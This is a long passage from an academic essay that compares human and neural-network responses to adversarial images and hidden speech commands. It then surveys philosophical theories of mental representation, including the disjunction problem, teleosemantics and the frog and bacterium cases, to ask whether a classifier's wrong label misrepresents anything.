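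In this last test, people chose the picture that the perturbation favoured 52% of the time when the changes were two steps in size. A network that the researchers had not used to make the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. The human result is only two percentage points above chance, but with 389 participants it was statistically reliable. Larger perturbations had larger effects, and across all four sizes together people were about 5 to 7 percentage points above chance. When people classified a single perturbed picture, they made few errors even at 16 steps.

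These results limit how much of the difference between people and networks the screen and the eye can explain. If a two-step change affects people's choices at all, some of it must get through both. It has very little influence on those choices compared with the rest of the picture, but it often determines a network's label. It is still unclear how much the eye weakens the change, so the experiments don't show whether people respond less because they see less of it or because they weigh it differently.

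Veerabadran and colleagues also compared two network designs. Convolutional networks build up an image from small neighbourhoods of pixels, while self-attention networks can relate distant parts of it directly. When 396 people chose between perturbations from the two, they more often chose the self-attention network's as looking like the target. These perturbations contained stronger edges, and people slightly preferred pictures whose perturbations had stronger edges. Since both designs predicted human choices to some extent, Veerabadran and colleagues think that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same subtle regularities in natural images.

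That is plausible, but how far an individual image biased people correlated only weakly with how far it biased a separate network (between 0.13 and 0.29 in the three tests).

### Guessing the network's label

Nguyen and colleagues described some of their fooling images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Zhou and Firestone tested this by limiting people to a fixed list of labels, as networks are. In most of their eight experiments, they showed people an adversarial image, told them a machine had given it a surprising label, and asked them to guess which one. The images stayed on the screen until people answered. The researchers recruited 200 people for each experiment except the one on three-dimensional objects, for which they recruited 400.

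Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many participants agreed with the network more often than chance. Dujmović and colleagues used the same data to calculate how often the average participant agreed. The table gives both figures as percentages.

| Images and choices | Participants above chance (Zhou and Firestone) | Average agreement (Dujmović and colleagues) | Agreement from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
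| Patterned fooling images: network's label or a random one | 98 | 74.2 | 50 |
| Same images: network's first or second choice | 91 | 61.6 | 50 |
| Same images: guess the network's label from 48 | 88 | 10.1 | 2.1 |
| Same images: "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90 | 10.0 | 2.1 |
| Static-like fooling images: match one of eight to a label | 81 | 29.0 | 12.5 |
| Perturbed handwritten digits: nine other digits | 89 | 16.0 | 11.1 |
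| Photographs with a small altered patch: two labels | 87 | 73.5 | 50 |
| 3D objects with an altered surface: two labels | 83 | 59.6 | 50 |

The two measures differed most when people chose from 48 labels. Someone who guessed would match the network on one image out of 48 on average. Zhou and Firestone counted people as agreeing with the network if they matched it on at least two images, and also counted half of those who matched it on exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45% of blindfolded participants would pass this test. None of the 335 real participants matched the network on half the images or more.

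Firestone reviewed the paper by Dujmović and colleagues for *eLife*, which published his comments. He compares the two measures to two ways of testing a diet. Researchers could report the average weight loss or the share of dieters who lost any weight, and the share is enough to refute someone who says the diet never works. He and Zhou wanted only to refute the claim that the images were *totally* unrecognisable. Firestone adds that Nguyen later wrote to him and Zhou that the phrase might have been an overstatement.

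Both sides are right about what they measured. People agree with the network more often than chance, so at least some of the images mean something to them, but average agreement is low when there are many labels to choose from.

Dujmović and colleagues ran experiments to find out why people's labels agreed with the network's. One of the fooling images contains a bright orange curve, and a network labels it "volcano" with over 99% confidence. People can guess "volcano" if the other options are unrelated, but the curve could equally suggest a lighter, a missile or a table lamp. The researchers showed ten such images to 200 people, who chose from four labels for each. When the alternatives were random, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. When the alternatives shared some visible feature with the image, agreement fell to 28.5%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

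The choice of image mattered just as much. The researchers took several fooling images for each of ten labels and asked 100 people which looked most and least like the labelled object. Another 200 people then tried to label them. They agreed with the network well above chance on the best matches and below chance on the worst, although the network was equally confident about both. In other experiments, agreement was at chance for static-like images that fool digit networks and for new ones that the researchers made to fool ImageNet networks.

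People might still agree with networks about images that fool many of them, since these images are less likely to depend on one network's quirks. Dujmović and colleagues therefore found 20 images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. People again chose the networks' label more often than chance when the alternative labels were random, but slightly less often than chance when the alternatives were well chosen.

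People and the network both respond to the orange curve, which is really in the picture and resembles something volcanoes often have. But people treat it as weak evidence that fits many objects, while the network gives one label nearly all of its confidence. This supports Freiesleben's suggestion that a network can be right about a feature and still give it too much weight. The static-like images from the later experiments show less overlap, because people found nothing in them that matched the labels.

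### Hidden speech commands

Adversarial examples also exist for sound. A computer can alter a spoken command so that a speech-recognition program still transcribes it but people hear only noise. In an earlier study, none of the listeners could write down the hidden words.

In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone object that transcription is a very demanding test. People often know more than they can report. For example, some patients with damage to the brain's visual areas say they can't see which way a line points, but answer correctly when they have to choose between horizontal and vertical. Lepori and Firestone therefore made altered recordings with the same method and gave people easier tasks, in five experiments with 100 participants each.

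In one experiment, people heard the same recording played forwards and backwards and had to choose which version contained speech. Both versions had the same length, loudness and range of frequencies, so people couldn't use those to choose. In other experiments, people supplied the last word of a familiar phrase that began in altered speech, such as "It is no use crying over spilled", or solved simple sums. In all five experiments, people who couldn't easily transcribe the recordings showed some understanding of them.

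The recordings began as real speech, and the alteration removed many of the features that people need to understand it. Unlike the classifier that mislabeled the panda, the program that transcribes the command is right about what the words were, and the people who hear only noise have missed them. The program is more sensitive than people to what remains of the speech, and it doesn't misrepresent anything by picking it up.

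The results are also a reason for caution about the image experiments. If people can understand part of a recording that they would describe as noise, their descriptions of an adversarial image may also leave out some of what they perceived. But the speech experiments can't show that this happens with the panda, because the panda picture was not made from a picture of a gibbon.

### People and robust networks

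Adversarial training makes networks resist small perturbations, so it might also make them respond more like people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, cite several studies that support this, including Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023). In these studies, images designed to change the responses of adversarially trained networks changed people's responses in corresponding ways.

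Some effects may also appear in brain activity. Veerabadran and colleagues describe a brain-imaging study in which early visual areas responded differently to adversarial perturbations and to random noise. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) used brain scans to build network-based models of areas that respond strongly to faces, bodies or scenes. Models based on robust networks responded to perturbations more like the brain than those based on standard networks did. But according to the paper, nobody knows how the brain areas themselves respond to these targeted patterns, so the result is evidence about the models more than about people.

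Reznik and colleagues tested robust networks more severely, by searching for images that the networks would label differently. They took four image classifiers, each trained to resist changes of up to 4/255, and paired them in every possible way. For each pair, a program adjusted the settings of an image generator until the two networks gave the picture different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". This produced 1,008 pictures, each containing something that looked like an object. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 168 pictures each, with no time limit.

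Each network agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures made to test it. The majority answer among other participants matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks did no better than chance even when all ten people who saw a picture gave the same answer.

The networks' rate of agreement with people had to average 50%, because the two networks in a pair always gave opposite answers and people had to choose one of those answers. Individual networks could still have scored well above or below that average. If one of them had classified pictures as people do, it would have matched them about 86% of the time and the others would have done worse, but none of the four stood out in this way.

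The researchers also tested 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures, which avoids this problem. On average, a network agreed with a person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks that resisted attacks better did not agree with people more often.

Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training only controls how a network classifies images very close to the training photographs. It does not determine where the boundary between "lion" and "race car" lies among images less like those photographs. A robust network can therefore share some of people's sensitivities, as the earlier studies found, and still classify many images differently than people do.

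### Whether people have adversarial examples

None of the experiments came close to making people call a clear photograph of bananas a "power drill", as ResNet-50 did after a tiny change. Elsayed and colleagues needed large perturbations and exposures of less than a tenth of a second to get an effect, and Veerabadran and colleagues found only a slight bias when people chose between two pictures. A sceptic can reasonably say that nobody has found a true adversarial example for human vision. The evidence also fits Wichmann and Geirhos's broader view that networks are promising but not yet adequate models of how people recognise objects.

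Veerabadran and colleagues claim only that perturbations made for networks push people slightly in the same direction. This could be true even if no perturbation ever made an unhurried person call a panda a gibbon. The objection therefore works against the stronger claim that people and networks are equally vulnerable, but not against this one.

Human adversarial examples are also hard to search for. An attack on a network uses its gradient, or at least thousands of its answers, and researchers have neither for a person. Elsayed and colleagues could only make perturbations for networks and hope that they would transfer to people. Reznik and colleagues cite the neuroscientist Kriegeskorte's suggestion that individual people may have their own vulnerabilities, which stay hidden because experimenters can't easily target one observer.

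For *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025), researchers made images near the boundary between two of a network's categories and asked people to classify them. They then adjusted networks to predict particular individuals' answers, which improved accuracy by about 2%, and used the adjusted networks to make images meant to steer each person's choice. This worked best for pairs such as crab and insect, or frog and turtle. However, these images are ambiguous by design, so steering someone's answer to them is much easier than changing what that person calls a clear photograph.

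Elsayed and colleagues point out that if adversarial examples are defined as images whose classification differs from human judgement, there can be none for people, whatever experiments show. They instead count an image as misclassified if its label differs from the one people gave the unaltered picture when they had enough time. By this standard, a person can also misclassify a perturbed picture.

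### Errors that people and networks share

The overlap between people and networks is further evidence against the strong version of the misrepresentation reading, in which perturbations are only noise. If a perturbation designed to make networks label an image "dog" also makes people slightly more likely to say "dog", it must contain something connected with dogs outside ImageNet, because people did not learn about dogs from that dataset.

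Evidence from people adds something to the evidence from transfer between networks, because networks could all share an artefact. Human vision developed very differently, so it is closer to the independent check that Buckner recommends. But the argument covers only the part of a perturbation that people respond to. The gap between 52% and 85.3% suggests that this part may be small, and the rest could still be artefacts or patterns peculiar to the dataset.

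Agreement between people and networks doesn't make a label correct, because they can share a bias that leads both to the same error. In Elsayed and colleagues' experiment, people who saw one perturbed picture of a spider for a fraction of a second often called it a snake. The perturbation was made to fool networks and also fooled people, but the picture still showed a spider.

A shared response can be correct, however. People can judge that one picture of an omelette looks more like a cat than another without saying that either shows a cat. If the perturbation in the picture they choose does add something slightly cat-like, they are right. Zhou and Firestone similarly point out that a fooling image can look like a bagel without appearing to be one. A network that must output "bagel" or some other label cannot indicate that difference.

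The person who briefly mistakes a spider for a snake is the clearest example in these experiments of the kind of error that the misrepresentation reading attributes to networks. We say she misperceived the spider because we already accept that her visual system represents animals. The network gives the same wrong label, perhaps in response to some of the same features, but that doesn't show that its internal states also represent animals. A device that only measured those features would give the picture the same label without representing a snake.

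## What it takes for a state to misrepresent

If someone glimpses a spider and takes it for a snake, their mental state misrepresents the spider only because that state is about snakes. A fuel gauge is about the level in the tank because its designers decided so. Nobody decided what a person's brain states are about, so something else must settle it. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, calls the question of what settles it the "content question" and writes that it has no agreed answer.

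The main theories try to explain what makes a state about something without relying on anyone who already understands the state. If a brain state were about snakes only because an interpreter took it that way, we would still have to explain why the interpreter's own thoughts are about snakes.

### The disjunction problem

A natural first idea is that a state is about whatever causes it. Smoke is a sign of fire because fire causes smoke, and a thought might be about horses because horses cause it. More exactly, a type of state R represents that an F is present if and only if every R is caused by an F.

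Suppose that horses regularly cause a state R in a farmer, and that one dark night a cow causes it too. We want to say that she mistook the cow for a horse. But if R represents whatever causes it, then R represents *a horse or a cow on a dark night*, which is true of the cow. The same reasoning rules out every other mistake, because anything that causes R becomes part of what R represents. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this famous as the disjunction problem (a disjunction is a statement with "or" in it), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains.

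Replacing causes with information does not help. For Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is what the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge therefore carries the information that there is fuel in the tank only if its reading makes this certain. One of Dretske's reasons for requiring certainty is that information should survive copying. If 90% were enough, a copy could match the original 91% of the time and a copy of the copy could match the first copy 91% of the time, but the two steps together might be only about 83% reliable. The information would be lost although each step had passed it on. The cost of requiring certainty is that information can never be false. Dretske compares "false information" to a decoy duck, which is not a kind of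 duck. Thoughts can be false, so a thought's content can't simply be the information it carries.

A looser notion of information, which requires only that a state vary with something in the world, has the same gap. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, imagine a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering her eyes. At first she reaches left for things on her right, and it is natural to say that her visual system misrepresents where they are. But her visual states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's, so the amount of information can't show that she is wrong.

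Even when a horse causes R, it is unclear what R is about. The horse reflects light, the light forms a pattern on the retina, and the pattern makes nerve cells fire. R could be about the horse (a *distal* content) or about the pattern of light at the eye (a *proximal* content). If R is about the pattern, it is also true on the dark night, because the cow produced that pattern, and so the farmer made no mistake.

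One repair is to count only causes that operate in normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. Cows don't look like horses in daylight, so R would be about horses. Fodor objected that this assumes R has the same content in the dark. The theory doesn't rule out that R means "horse" by day and "horse or cow" by night.

### Dretske on learning and function

Dretske's first answer was that a state gets its content while someone is learning. A teacher shows a child horses in good conditions until the child has a state that responds to them. If a cow triggers that state after the lessons end, the state is false.

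Fodor doubted that there is any principled point at which learning stops. His deeper objection is that if the child had met a cow on a dark night during the lessons, the cow would have triggered the state then too. So we could equally say that the child learned to detect anything that is either a horse or a cow on a dark night. We could rule this out by adding that the teacher meant "horse", but then the content of the child's thought would depend on the content of the teacher's thought, which needs explaining too.

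Dretske later used functions to explain misrepresentation. In biology, an organ's function is usually the effect that led natural selection to favour organs of that kind. An organ can have a function that it fails to perform. A damaged pineal gland, for example, still has the function of secreting the hormone melatonin, even if it can't secrete any. Theories that explain content by functions of this sort are *teleosemantic*. On Dretske's version, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it misrepresents when it occurs without that thing.

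Learning can also give a state its function, as the philosopher Stich explains in describing Dretske's account of belief. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a tone is playing. A state in its brain already indicates the tone, and conditioning connects that state to pressing the lever *because* it indicates the tone. Indicating the tone is now the state's function. If an electrode triggers the state in silence, the rat's brain represents a tone that isn't playing.

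The main difficulty is that the state indicates the tone only by indicating vibrations in the ear. A process that favours the state for indicating the tone will also favour it for indicating the vibrations, so the state's function may not determine which of the two it represents. In the case of Dretske's bacterium, discussed below, whether a state misrepresents depends on which of two such things it represents.

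### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor looked for a difference between horses and cows in the causal laws themselves, without appealing to history. Cows on dark nights trigger R only because they look like horses, and horses trigger R. If horses stopped triggering it, cows would stop too. But if cows stopped triggering R, perhaps because the farmer bought a better lamp, horses would still do so. On Fodor's theory, R therefore means "horse" if

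1. it is a law that horses cause R;
2. anything else that causes R does so only because horses do, and the reverse is not true;
3. this dependence holds at the present moment, and not just in the history of how R developed.

R is then false whenever one of the dependent causes produces it. The last condition is meant to exclude cases such as Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a conditioned dog salivate only because food made it salivate earlier, but salivating is not a thought about food.

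The philosophers Adams and Aizawa pointed out that a well-placed electrode could probably trigger almost any brain state, whether or not horses also trigger it. The electrode's effect would not depend on horses in the way condition 2 requires, so that condition would almost never hold.

Proximal causes are a problem here too. Suppose horses trigger R only through one pattern of light at the eye. If horses changed colour and stopped producing the pattern, the pattern would still trigger R. Horses' ability to trigger R therefore depends on the pattern's ability to do so, and not the other way round, so on this account R means the pattern. In reality many different sights and sounds connect horses to R, so there may be no basic law linking one cause to R on which the other links depend.

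Several critics also suspect that the theory is circular. The obvious explanation for why cows would trigger R only because horses do is that the farmer mistakes the cows for horses, but this is true only if R already means "horse".

### Millikan and the users of a signal

Ruth Millikan looks at how a state is used as well as what causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes her theory in terms of a *producer*, which makes a signal, and a *consumer*, which responds to it. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors survive when danger was nearby, so the slap means that there is danger at that place and time. If a beaver slaps the water when there is no danger, the signal is false and the others waste energy diving.

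Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, applies a similar idea to vervet monkeys, which climb trees at one alarm call and look up at another. The first call is about leopards and the second about eagles, because climbing helps the monkeys survive leopards and looking up helps them survive eagles.

Inside a single animal, the producer of a signal might be a sense organ and the consumer the system that moves the limbs. The signal's content is whatever must be true for the consumer to do its job in the way that explains why it evolved. This account easily allows for error, because a signal can mean danger even if most such signals are false alarms, as long as the true ones saved enough lives.

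The usual complaint about Millikan's theory is that it gives some states the wrong content. Paul Pietroski imagined the kimu, colour-blind creatures, some of which have a mutation that produces a brain state B in response to red. Kimu with the mutation enjoy being in B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, B means that there are no snorf here. Pietroski points out that these kimu would join a crowd of snorf carrying a red flag, and might not recognise a snorf standing in front of them. He thinks B means "red", which would make it true of the flag.

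Millikan accepts the result. She asks how else a tortoise could think of a plant as food, since the plant's nutritional value is invisible and so can't trigger the thought.

### Neander and what a system can respond to

Karen Neander also bases content on functions, but on those of the producer. For her, a state R in a sensory system represents C if natural selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C. She adds a clause to exclude proximal contents, such as the light that C reflects. Selection also favoured responding to that light, but only as a means of responding to C, so R represents C and not the light.

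A system can't evolve to respond to something that has no effect on it. Kimu eyes react to red, not to the absence of snorf, so the state B means "red", as Pietroski wanted. A state misrepresents when something other than its proper cause produces it. For example, a grey patch can look reddish beside a green one, and the viewer's state for red is then false.

Neander limits the theory to sensory states. It could not cover all thought, because people can think about future events, which do not cause those thoughts. Some perceptual states are also difficult for the theory. People judge distance partly from visual cues that tend to accompany distance but are not effects of it, and critics doubt that a causal theory can count the resulting states as being about distance.

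### Shea and the explanation of success

Shea starts from what representations are meant to explain. A rat that has explored a maze can reach the food from many starting points. If it does so using an internal state that corresponds to the food's location, the state's accuracy helps explain why the rat gets there. If the rat runs to an empty corner instead, the state's inaccuracy helps explain the failure.

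For this to work, something must count as success. Shea calls it a *task function*, and it has two parts. First, the system must produce the outcome *robustly*, that is, in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not meet this requirement, but one that also closes them when the light changes just about does. Second, something must have made the outcome stable, such as natural selection, learning from feedback or the outcome's past contribution to the organism's survival. Shea allows deliberate design as an alternative to these.

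A state's content then comes from the relation to the world that the system uses to perform the task. Often this is a correlation, as when a brain state tends to occur while an animal is in one part of a maze. It can also be a structural match, as between a map and a town. The state misrepresents when the condition it stands for does not hold.

Some critics think these requirements are too easy to meet, as the case of the plant suggests. The theory also resembles Millikan's closely enough that it may have the same problems with overly specific contents.

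Theories based on history face a further objection from Donald Davidson. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, talks and acts just as Davidson would. But it has no evolutionary past, so on the standard teleosemantic theories its brain states have no functions and it has no thoughts, true or false. Many people find this very hard to believe. Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition is mistaken, much as people in 1700 could have been wrong about whether water could be something other than H₂O.

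Shea's theory softens the result. Landau and Keren (2026) explain in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that, on this theory, Swampman would have no settled contents at first but would acquire them as it learned from its successes and failures. They add that because the theory allows contents to come from learning, it can also apply to trained networks, which did not evolve either.

### The frog and the pellet

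A frog shoots out its tongue at small, dark things that move past it. In the wild these are often flies, but the frog will also snap at a moving pellet. Whether it misrepresents the pellet depends on the content of the visual state that triggers this response. The table compares three candidates for that content.

| What the frog snaps at | "Food is there" | "A fly is there" | "Something small, dark and moving is there" |
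|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | True | True | True |
| A small edible beetle | True | False | True |
| A moving pellet | False | False | True |
| An experimenter's hand | False | False | False |

The last row is a real case. Frogs with damage to a brain area called the thalamus try to catch hands and even their own limbs. That is an error under all three contents, so the theories differ only about healthy frogs.

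Fodor used the frog against teleosemantics in general. If everything small, dark and moving in a pond is a fly, and every fly there is small, dark and moving, then snapping at flies is exactly as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things, and natural selection can't favor one over the other. The problem remains in real ponds, where the match is imperfect, because two facts help explain why the frog's visual system evolved. It reacted to small, dark, moving things, and this brought the frog food.

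Millikan argues that the frog's signal means food. The tongue's function is to feed the frog, and it does so only if the signal coincides with something edible, so the pellet makes the signal false. Neander objects that this reasoning would make the content absurdly detailed. A diseased fly, or a healthy one with a crow next to it, would not have helped the frog's ancestors, so the signal should mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that nothing reaching the frog's eye carries information about infections or crows, and that the visual system can't have the function of producing signals that match such conditions.

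Neander holds that the frog represents a small, dark, moving thing, because its eye reacts to size, darkness and motion and not to nutritional value. She argues that this is also the content scientists need to explain how frogs see, since visual systems normally detect an object's surface features before anything that depends on them. On this view, the frog sees the pellet correctly.

Some philosophers also defend the content "a fly is there". Manolo Martínez argues that the signal is about the natural kind whose members usually have all these properties together. Others think the frog's state has no single exact content, and one of them, Bergman, compares this to harmless vagueness.

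Everyone in this debate agrees on what the frog's eye detects and what its stomach needs. The frog also goes without a meal whichever theory is right. Neander can explain this by saying that the frog detected the right features when they didn't belong to food. A creature can therefore fail by acting on an accurate state, so its failure alone does not show that it misrepresented anything.

### The bacterium and the bar magnet

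Dretske wanted a case of misrepresentation that didn't involve minds, and he looked for one in marine bacteria that need oxygen-free water. They contain magnetosomes, tiny magnets that line up with the surrounding magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, magnetic north also slopes downwards, so bacteria that swim that way reach the oxygen-free sediment on the sea floor. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, where they die.

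Near the bar magnet, the alignment of the magnets is false if it means "oxygen-free water is this way", but true if it means "the local magnetic field points this way", because the bar magnet is now part of that field. An intermediate content, "the Earth's magnetic north is this way", is also false near the bar magnet, but it is true if someone moves the bacterium to the southern hemisphere. Swimming north there takes the bacterium upwards, so only the content about oxygen is false.

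Dretske saw that his theory gave no way to choose between these contents. The magnets indicate oxygen-free water by indicating the direction of the field, so if they have the function of indicating one, they arguably have the function of indicating the other. He concluded that the bacterium was not a clear case of error.

Giving the bacterium a second way to find oxygen-free water would not be enough. If it could also detect dim light, its state might mean "magnetic north this way or less light this way", another disjunction of proximal conditions. Dretske proposed that a creature must be able to *learn* new ways of detecting the same distal thing, with no fixed limit. The state could not then be about a complete list of proximal conditions, because there would be no such list, and only the distal thing would stay the same. But this seems to rule out error in any innate perceptual system,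 and Dretske later appears to have dropped it as a general requirement.

According to the lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, Millikan holds that magnetosomes direct the bacteria away from oxygen, not towards north. On her theory, the bar magnet produces an error because the swimming mechanism needs oxygen-free water. Neander's reasoning about the frog would imply that there is no error, since a magnetosome reacts to the magnetic field and not to oxygen.

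Shea's theory might not count the alignment as a representation at all, because a response to only one kind of input is not robust. Real bacteria may respond more robustly than the ones in Dretske's example. In the laboratory they swim along the field when oxygen levels are high, so they seem to respond to oxygen as well.

Many philosophers would call the magnetosome a mere detector, a mechanism that responds to one kind of stimulus with a fixed effect. *Strong Liberal Representationalism* argues that many detectors are genuine representations, because attributing content to their states helps explain behaviour and allows for misrepresentation. Dretske's bacterium is a hard test of that view, since we can describe the magnet, the field and the swimming completely without mentioning content. But this description doesn't explain why a mechanism that normally keeps bacteria alive killed these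 ones. One possible explanation is that the magnetosome indicated oxygen-free water where there was none.

### Conditions that most theories share

These theories differ on the pellet and the bar magnet, but most have roughly the same requirements for misrepresentation.

- The state has a determinate content, which excludes at least some of the things that can trigger it. In the online discussion *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan doubts that any of the informational or teleological theories makes content precise enough, because the relations they rely on connect a thought to cows and equally to brief stages of cows. Error does not always need such precision. A horse on a dark night is neither a cow nor a stage of one, so a thought with either content would be false of it.
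- The standard for being right is independent of the present response. Dretske, Millikan and Neander find it in past learning or selection, and Fodor finds it in what the response depends on. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, thinks this is still not independent enough. If objects turned out to have no colours, our colour experiences would be wrong every time, but theories that base content on what a state tracks have difficulty allowing for errors as regular as that.
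- The error explains something that the physical causes alone do not. Shea puts the most weight on this. If the farmer tries to saddle the cow, the false thought "horse" explains what she is doing, whereas the thought "horse or cow on a dark night" would leave it puzzling.

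## What a classifier's label claims and who sets the standard

The word "gibbon" under a photograph usually means that the photograph shows a gibbon. If GoogLeNet's output means that too, it is false of the altered panda photograph. But the output could mean something else, and under some of those other meanings it is true. The table applies four possible meanings to the panda photograph and to a photograph of a lifelike toy gibbon. The toy is included to distinguish meanings that give the same result for the panda.

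| What "gibbon" might mean | True of the altered panda? | True of the toy gibbon? |
|---|---|---|
| The picture shows a gibbon | No | No |
| People would label this picture "gibbon" | No | Probably |
| "Gibbon" fits this picture better than any other label on the list | No, if people judge the fit; yes, if the network's scores do | Probably, if people judge the fit |
| This picture carries patterns that went with "gibbon" in training | Perhaps | Probably |

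Whether "gibbon" fits best depends on who sets the standard. People would say that "panda", which is also on GoogLeNet's list, fits much better. If the standard is the network's own scores, the claim that its label fits best is always true, because the network outputs whichever label has the highest score. The claim then gives no information about what is in the picture.

The claim about training patterns is harder to judge. Ilyas and colleagues showed that standard attacks often add patterns that help to recognise the new class, but their experiments did not use this picture. The attack on the panda also pushed the network away from "panda" without aiming at "gibbon". The altered picture still contains many patterns that went with "panda" in training. If labels meant only that such patterns were present, "panda" would also be true of the picture, and there would be no reason to prefer "gibbon".

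Zhou and Firestone suggest that a classifier's label means something close to "best fit". People have separate concepts for looking *like* a thing and looking *to be* that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without looking to be one. A snakeskin shoe has some of a snake's features, but nobody takes it for a snake. An image classifier's list of labels can't express this difference. Its training doesn't teach the difference either, since each training picture comes with one label and no note of what else it resembles.

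Zhou and Firestone add that people have both a fast, effortless way of recognising objects and a slower way of reasoning about them, while networks have no such division. It may therefore be wrong to say that a network recognised a bagel when it labelled a golden blob "bagel". Both the network and the people in their experiments may just have been picking the most suitable label available.

This is a good defence of the label "bagel", because no label on the list is right for a golden blob. It works much less well for the panda, because someone who knew the task was only to choose the best match would still choose "panda".

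### Meaning borrowed from designers and users

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a bank customer, Lucie, who can't get a mortgage because a neural network has given her a credit score of 550. The bank tells her the number represents her creditworthiness, and she asks what *makes* it mean that. A diagram of the network's 150,000 or so connections doesn't answer her question, but the network's history helps more. Engineers trained it on millions of old cases until its outputs came close to the scores that human assessors had given. With different training data, the same program could have ended up estimating people's political affiliation. Cappelen and Dever conclude that we can't find out what an output means by studying the network's internal computations, and have to look at factors outside the network.

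The most obvious outside factor is what people intend. GoogLeNet's engineers wanted its output to name the object in the photograph, so by their standard the label "gibbon" is false for the altered photograph of a panda. The label gets its meaning from their intentions, just as a fuel gauge's reading gets its meaning from the intentions of the gauge's designers.

But even a coin toss can have borrowed meaning. Someone could write "panda" on one side of a coin and "gibbon" on the other, and toss it to label photographs. If it came up "gibbon" for a panda, the label would be false, but the coin wouldn't have mistaken the panda for anything. Similarly, the designers' intentions explain why GoogLeNet's output is wrong, but they don't show that any state inside the network was false.

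Users can also give an output a new meaning. A security team might run every picture through two classifiers and treat a disagreement as a sign of tampering. For that team, "gibbon" from one classifier and "panda" from the other would together be a useful and accurate warning.

Cappelen and Dever consider someone who wants to avoid talk of meaning and so treats a stop-sign detector's output only as *evidence* of a stop sign, as we might treat a dark cloud as evidence of rain. Cappelen and Dever reply that calling the system a stop-sign detector already assumes too much. All we know is that it reacts to some very complicated property of photographs, which they call S, and that most of the training photographs of stop signs had S while most of the others did not. An adversarial perturbation shows that S and stop signs don't always occur together. It causes a *mis*classification only if the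 system was detecting stop signs rather than S.

Cappelen and Dever go further and doubt that we have good reason to expect S to accompany stop signs in new photographs. This seems too strong, because classifiers usually do well when engineers test them on photographs kept out of training. Such tests support the link between S and stop signs for photographs from similar sources, though perhaps not for altered ones. Cappelen and Dever don't regard their argument as conclusive. They suspect that a full theory of when such a system is reliable would be close to a theory of content.

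Someone who holds the sensitivity reading might accept S as the meaning of the label. The altered panda would then have GoogLeNet's equivalent of S for gibbons, and the output would be true. But if S is whatever makes the network give the label, the network can never be wrong, because an ordinary blurred photograph that it mislabels would also have S. This is the disjunction problem again, and avoiding it requires a standard that does not depend on the network's present response.

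### Standards that come from training

Training could provide such a standard. Teleosemantic theories base a state's content on the function for which some process selected it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that the training of language models is such a process. Their argument is about the models' internal activity, not their text output, and it extends naturally to image classifiers, which learn in a similar way. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors, so a state that helps produce correct labels becomes established because it helps. This is more like how Dretske's rat learned to press a lever during a tone than like natural selection among competing animals.

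On this account, the state that leads to the label "gibbon" has the function of occurring when the picture should be labeled "gibbon". The altered panda triggers that state even though the picture should be labeled "panda", so the state is false.

One objection is that training also rewarded responding to the non-robust pattern. The best classifier in the cat-and-dog example relied mainly on the fragile measurement because that measurement predicted the label so well. If training selected a state because it responds to a pattern, the state's function is to detect that pattern, and it does so correctly even when an attacker has put the pattern there.

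A defender of the misrepresentation reading can reply that training did not treat the pattern and the label equally. It rewarded the output "gibbon" whenever a photograph was labeled "gibbon", even if the pattern was absent, and penalized that output when a photograph had the pattern but a different label. This is a reason to think that the classifier's state is about gibbons, but it won't persuade everyone. Natural selection likewise rewarded frogs for catching food, and Neander still denies that the frog's visual state is about food.

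The reward depends on the label, not on the animal. Some of Nakkiran's black images and white images had the wrong label, and training rewarded the network for reproducing it. If function comes from reward, a network that classified one of those mislabeled black images as "white" was doing what training had selected it to do. The people who supplied the labels therefore set any standard that comes from training, and that standard includes their mistakes.

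Adversarial training changes this history by giving the altered panda the label "panda", so a network's error increases if it follows the added pattern instead of the animal's shape. If a network still makes this mistake after such training, the case for saying that it misrepresents the picture is stronger than it is for GoogLeNet, whose ordinary training did not deliberately include pictures where the pattern and the shape suggested different labels.

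### Human judgement as the correct answer

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, makes the correct label part of the definition of an adversarial example. Let f(x) be the label that a classifier gives to x, and let d measure the distance between two inputs. An input x′ is adversarial to x if

d(x, x′) < ε, f(x′) ≠ f(x) and f(x′) ≠ y_true(x′),

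where ε is the largest distance allowed and y_true(x′) is the objectively correct label for x′. He notes that this label often comes from human experts, and that some inputs don't have one, because experts disagree or because the input is unrealistic. A fooling image may have no correct label, and then the definition can't count the network's answer as a mistake.

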